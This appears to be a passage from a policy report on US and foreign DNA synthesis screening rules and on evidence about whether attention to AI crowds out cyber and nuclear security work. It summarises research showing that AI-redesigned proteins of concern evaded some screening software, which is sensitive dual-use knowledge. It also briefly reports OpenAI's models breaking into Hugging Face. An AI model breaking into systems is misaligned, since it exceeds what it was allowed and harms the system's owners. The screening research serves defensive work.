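Its largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The May 2025 order sought to cover these buyers too.

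### Pending laws in the United States and abroad

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills into one that covers every supplier, requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year, and has NIST run screening tests. It hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills then, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Legislators in New York and California have also proposed screening laws.

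The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require all companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins, writing before the new US policy came out, expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, but Mehta and Hopkins describe it as voluntary and without an enforcement mechanism like the US funding condition.

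American rules may influence foreign suppliers before those laws do. US buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of global synthetic DNA purchases, so a foreign supplier that wants federally funded customers has a reason to comply. The largest Chinese suppliers already belong to the industry consortium and say that they screen, although China has no national screening policy.

### The Science study of AI-designed proteins

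Most screening software looks for similarity to known sequences. AI tools can design a protein that differs in sequence from a known one but may still do the same job, and the software might not recognise it.

In October 2025 the journal Science published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft researchers. The team used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the results through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After developers updated the software, it detected far more of them, but not all.

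The team did not make the proteins in a laboratory, so it could not tell how many would have worked. NIST later tested this with Microsoft and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. The AI-designed versions had a predicted structure similar to the originals but did not necessarily keep their function. Some of the designs the software missed may therefore have been harmless. This is only moderately reassuring, because performance differed between AI methods in a larger NIST evaluation of more than 30,000 enzyme variants, and newer methods could do better.

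In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) retested four updated programs on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Several of the researchers work for DNA suppliers or makers of screening tools, so they have an interest in showing that screening works, but they also call for new approaches, which is less convenient for those companies. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes one such approach, in which software would predict what a sequence does instead of only looking for similarities to known sequences.

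Screening needs some AI-specific research to keep up with new design tools, even though the duty to screen does not mention AI. This research also has wider benefits because suppliers use the updated software on every order.

### What the link to AI did for screening

The AI order told agencies to adopt a funding condition that biosecurity specialists had long wanted and the advisory board had recommended nearly 17 years earlier. A framework followed six months after the order. Two screening bills from July 2023 had not advanced. People in the field were pleased, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* called the order "a welcome development" that would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen.

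AI policy carried over into DNA synthesis screening, but it was not the only source of support. Mehta and Hopkins list 18 federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. Only four of the 18 mention AI in their titles, and six came before the AI order. The list is a poor measure of influence because a letter from a member of Congress counts the same as an executive order, but it shows that interest was growing before the AI order, partly because of the coronavirus pandemic.

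AI companies themselves have since lobbied for screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Such a law would cost their companies little, since DNA suppliers would do the screening. But the letter was also signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to pay for it. Many of these manufacturers already screen and would benefit if their competitors had to do the same.

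The link to AI also made the framework vulnerable to changes in AI policy that had nothing to do with DNA. One such change removed its legal basis shortly before its main requirement was due. NIST kept working on screening, but the deadlines in the AI order no longer applied.

AI does not explain the whole delay, though. Screening was without an executive order for only three and a half months. A new order devoted to biological research came in May 2025, but the replacement policy took another 18 months. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at HHS. New Zealand's screening mandate has also been delayed, with no link to AI, because it is part of a gene technology bill that stalled over rules on genetically modified organisms.

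Both American orders were vulnerable because one president can undo another's policy without Congress. The November 2026 policy has the same weakness. A statute would be more durable, whether legislators presented it as a biosecurity law or an AI law.

### The case for a separate biosecurity law

There are still good reasons to write the statute about biology. A law that required screening only for AI-designed sequences would be nearly useless, because suppliers usually cannot tell whether a customer used AI to design a sequence. The agencies that understand pathogens already have the relevant powers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) urged Congress to clarify the government's authority over DNA synthesis and benchtop machines under laws that already regulate dangerous biological agents.

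Biosecurity laws can also become outdated or badly targeted. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the related virus used in the vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony, and the advisory board recommended repeal two years later. The EU's fixed compute threshold has a similar problem. The 2026 policy avoids this problem by leaving the list of sequences of concern to NIST, which can update it as the science changes. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may shape the rules to suit themselves.

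A broader biosecurity law could also cover matters such as laboratory safety, which the AI order's provisions on buying and checking DNA left out. Laboratory safety came under the May 2025 order and a separate July 2026 policy on high-risk research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all. The 2026 policy addresses AI within a general framework for laboratory research, unlike the 2023 order, which placed DNA screening, a general safeguard, in a framework for AI.

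*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a wider programme. It covers screening and laboratory regulation in one section on prevention, and gives separate chapters to disease monitoring, tracing the source of an attack, response and resilience. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the present US system is structurally unable to detect some kinds of threat, which better screening alone would not change.

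Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in any pandemic. Screening can make a deliberate attack harder, but it does not protect against a virus that spreads from farm animals.

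## Evidence on whether attention to AI displaces other security work

Money for DNA screening could have gone to vaccines or hospitals, and much the same is true of any security spending. Spending on a new field displaces an older one only if the older one loses something it would otherwise have had, which is hard to show.

### What would prove displacement

A convincing case that attention to AI displaces other security work needs evidence of a fixed limit on money, staff or time, because without one both can grow. It also needs a measurable fall in other security work and no better explanation for that fall.

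Suppose two similar hospitals each take 20 days to patch a serious flaw. One moves three of its ten security engineers to an AI project, and a year later its patches take 32 days. The other has no AI project, but its patches also slow, to 26 days, because there are more flaws to fix. The AI project then accounts for about six of the first hospital's 12 extra days. Someone who looked only at the first hospital would blame the AI project for all 12 days. Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this for any security field.

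The hardest part of showing that attention to AI displaces other security work is usually ruling out other explanations. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes a related claim, that talk of AI catastrophe creates hype and investment and so distracts people from AI's present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT led to more investment, which led to more worry about catastrophe. Similarly, a model like Mythos could both prompt a government to set up a task force and overload the people who repair software, even if the task force took no resources from them.

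Several of the earlier cases fail one of these tests. CISA lost staff, but the cuts began before the alarm about Mythos. AI sped up the switch to new encryption, and AI policy tied funding to DNA screening.

### Research on limited attention

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage cycle of public attention. At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then an alarming event makes people eager to solve it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, their interest fades, and another issue takes its place. Downs added that agencies and programmes created at the height of interest often survive. Software repair could therefore keep its funding even if public attention shifted to AI.

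Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy tends to stay the same for years and then change abruptly. Specialists in committees and agencies handle most issues, and they can work on many at once. Presidents and party leaders can deal with only a few at a time, and large changes tend to come when an issue reaches them. On this theory, AI is more likely to take ministers' time away from other subjects than to take engineers away from patching servers.

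Senator Bernie Sanders invited three people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to talk about the dangers of AI at a Senate briefing on 16 September 2026. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that none of them had spent a career in cyber security or in investigating computer break-ins. Lee, who works in cyber security, wants the field included in such discussions. His complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the briefing took attention away from cyber security, because the senators might otherwise have spent the time on an unrelated subject.

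### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The most direct experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

The two political scientists randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, and the control group read nothing. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

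Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. This question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they rated likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they rated all three. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the answers, compared with reading nothing.

| | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
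|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 American | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | 4,800 American |
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few results would probably look significant by chance. After correcting for this, only three figures in the table remain statistically significant: the two for catastrophe and the +0.18 for immediate harms in the first study. The stories made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

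Only the −0.42 estimate suggests distraction. It fell just short of statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi therefore describe the results on impact as mixed and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But it is weak evidence about displacement in security work, because participants can rate both catastrophe and bias as very important, while a ministry that assigns more of its analysts to AI has fewer for other work. The experiments also didn't measure how officials spend their time, and they compared one AI danger with another, so they cannot show whether AI draws concern away from water utilities or nuclear weapons. The researchers did ask some participants how important other social issues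 were, which is closer to that question, but the main article doesn't report the result.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

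### Officials' warnings about the basics

Security officials have worried throughout 2026 that attention to AI could distract from other security work. In August, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Black Hat conference that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" but coping with a faster pace while running old systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The same theme dominated the Billington summit in Washington in September. In *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, Geller (2026) reported that Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said the attacks of the next 18 months could be prevented by "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday". He meant measures such as multifactor authentication and tracking who has access to what. Catriona Robinson, the head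 of New Zealand's cyber agency, advised organisations to resist "the breathless rush to grab the sexy new tools", according to CIO Dive.

The NCSC made a similar point in a 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers used no new kind of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

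The agency's sample includes only attacks it has seen. The tools behind these attacks make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders notice them. The agency is less likely to learn of quieter attacks, so its sample may make AI-assisted attacks look easier to stop than they are.

None of these officials showed that organisations had neglected the basics because of AI. Sean Cairncross, then the US national cyber director, instead blamed long-standing underinvestment in basic security, and said at Billington that AI had exposed problems that had been "latent in this space for decades" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). If he is right, the neglect began before AI, and AI has made it more harmful.

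The officials also used concern about AI to promote ordinary security. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attacks within months. Their advice to business leaders included prioritizing foundational security practices, according to NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). In November Britain's agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for the country's weaknesses and called for urgent investment, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). In these cases attention to AI carried over to other security work, but the statements don't show that any money was committed.

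### What organisations cut and added

Surveys give a better idea of what organisations did. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey is especially useful because the government has no security product to sell and asks many of the same questions each year. The table shows the share of British businesses that reported each measure.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewalls | 78% | 66% | 75% |
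| Limits on administrator rights | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| A board member responsible for cyber security | 38% | 30% | 30% |

Basic security got worse before most businesses had heard of ChatGPT. Interviews for the 2023 survey ended that January, two months after the chatbot's release. The survey report attributed the decline to small firms becoming more worried about inflation and the economy. The two technical measures recovered most of their losses the following year, when AI was widely covered in the news, whereas displacement would predict a decline.

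The figures on board responsibility fit the displacement claim a little better. The share did not recover in 2024 and fell to 27 per cent in 2025, when AI could well have been competing for directors' time. This would also match Baumgartner and Jones's view that attention is scarcest at the top. But eight points of the 11-point decline came before 2024, so something else must have started it. The survey also doesn't measure how much a firm spends on security or how many security staff it employs.

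ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security professionals, surveys about 16,000 of them a year. In 2024, 37 per cent reported budget cuts and 25 per cent reported layoffs in their security teams. The figures for 2025 were almost the same. If organisations had sharply shifted money from security to AI, both figures should have risen, unless an improving economy offset the effect.

The most suggestive budget data come from IANS, which sells advice to security chiefs. Its 2025 survey found that security budgets grew by an average of 4 per cent, half the previous year's rate, while security's share of IT spending fell from 11.9 to 10.9 per cent. A company that matched both averages would have increased its total IT spending by about 13.5 per cent (1.04 × 11.9 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 1.135). Some of that growth probably went to AI. Because the security budget still grew, its smaller share is evidence of displacement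 only if the company would otherwise have spent more on security.

These surveys all came before Mythos, and the evidence since then is thinner. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Jones, 2026) describes growing pressure on corporate security chiefs to keep their businesses running through attacks. The volume of repair work has clearly risen. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Linux runs most of the world's servers, and these patches protect those servers whether or not they are used for AI.

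If security work has a fixed limit, it is most likely the number of staff. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some companies are refusing clients because they cannot handle a rise in attacks, which they attribute to AI, although others disagree that there is a problem. A bakery that cannot find anyone to investigate a break-in to its computers has lost protection, but the investigators are busy with other break-ins, not AI policy. On the companies' account, attackers' use of AI has displaced the bakery's case, and less government attention to AI would not free investigators to take it.

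The number of staff also limits security work slightly less than it used to, because AI can do some of it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed what the models had done. Lee says the two organisations spent about $400,000 on AI usage over six days. A small business could not afford that, but a company or government with enough money can now use AI for some of the analysis it once had to hire people to do.

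### Old attacks at a new speed

The advice to concentrate on the basics has a weakness, because even familiar methods can become a different problem for defenders when attackers use AI to apply them faster and at greater scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to leave attackers' goals largely unchanged but to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

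Patching shows why speed matters. Suppose a company installs updates every 90 days, patches come out at random times in between, and attackers need 60 days to work out how to use each flaw. Two-thirds of the flaws are repaired before anyone can attack them. The average flaw is open to attack for

(90 − 60)² ÷ (2 × 90) = 5 days

If AI cuts the attackers' preparation to two days, the average becomes

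(90 − 2)² ÷ (2 × 90) ≈ 43 days

The company has done nothing differently, but its exposure is more than eight times as long. If it switches to weekly updates, its average exposure falls to about 1.8 days, so patching still works. However, it has to schedule, test and install updates 52 times a year instead of four.

Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, drew the same conclusion at Billington. She said organisations can no longer patch once a quarter and need to patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Her advice is compatible with Bilnoski's, but it shows that the basics have become more expensive. A security team with a flat budget will fall behind even if none of its money is diverted to AI.

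Officials disagree more about how long the difficult period will last than about the direction of change. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run on their own. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by late September attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise. Joseph Alm, a US assistant secretary responsible for cyber risk, expects a "multiyear phase where everyone is vulnerable", followed by something more normal, according to Claims Journal (2026). On 1 December the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

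### Philanthropic money for nuclear risk

Work on reducing nuclear risk is a useful test because it involves few of the same people as cyber security. If attention to AI takes resources from work on other dangers in general, the effect is likely to appear in nuclear work, because some donors see both AI and nuclear weapons as possible causes of a global catastrophe and choose between them.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has estimated that the field's total philanthropic funding fell from about $50 million a year to roughly $30 million. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave the field more than $100 million from 2014 to 2020 and paid for more than half of some organisations' work, according to a 2021 report in Politico. It then decided to stop funding the field after a final round of grants.

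MacArthur said it decided to end its nuclear programme because the programme was not working. In 2015 it had begun a large, time-limited effort to reduce the world's stocks of material that can be used in nuclear weapons. An outside evaluation found no clear way to reach that goal, partly because relations between the nuclear powers had worsened. The decision was public by mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

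In October 2025, MacArthur helped launch Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society. But MacArthur had decided to leave nuclear risk more than four years earlier, and there is no sign that it did so to free up money for AI.

AI may have had more effect on whether anyone replaced MacArthur's nuclear funding. In 2023, a donor worried about human extinction could have filled the gap for $20 million a year, but may have chosen AI safety instead. Such displacement is plausible but leaves almost no evidence, because foundations seldom publish the grants they decided not to make. Some organizations focused on AI also funded nuclear work. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on AI, gave about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI risk, runs a fund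 for nuclear weapons policy.

### The end of New START and talks on AI in nuclear command

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspectors to check. The order of events suggests that the treaty lapsed for reasons other than attention to AI, although AI was prominent in diplomacy by then.

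| Date | Event | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspections stop | The pandemic |
| February 2021 | The two countries extend the treaty for five years | The treaty allowed only one extension |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends its participation | US support for Ukraine |
| July 2024 | China suspends separate arms control talks with the United States | US arms sales to Taiwan |
| February 2026 | New START expires | No agreement on a replacement |

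In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not make a formal agreement. Accepting the offer would have taken very little of anyone's time, so a shortage of negotiators was not the obstacle.

AI comes up in nuclear diplomacy mainly because of the fear that a country might let software decide whether to launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, with the United States and Russia opposed. Nobody publishes how many hours diplomats spend on the subject, but judging by the UN's output, its share is small. This was one of the several dozen disarmament resolutions that the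 Assembly passes every year.

The agreement between Biden and Xi was partly relabelling, since American policy had already required human control in 2022 and the United States promised nothing new. An easy agreement like this could still do harm if it let both leaders claim progress while avoiding the harder subject of how many weapons each side has. But China had broken off talks on that subject four months earlier because of Taiwan, so dropping AI from the agenda would probably not have revived them.
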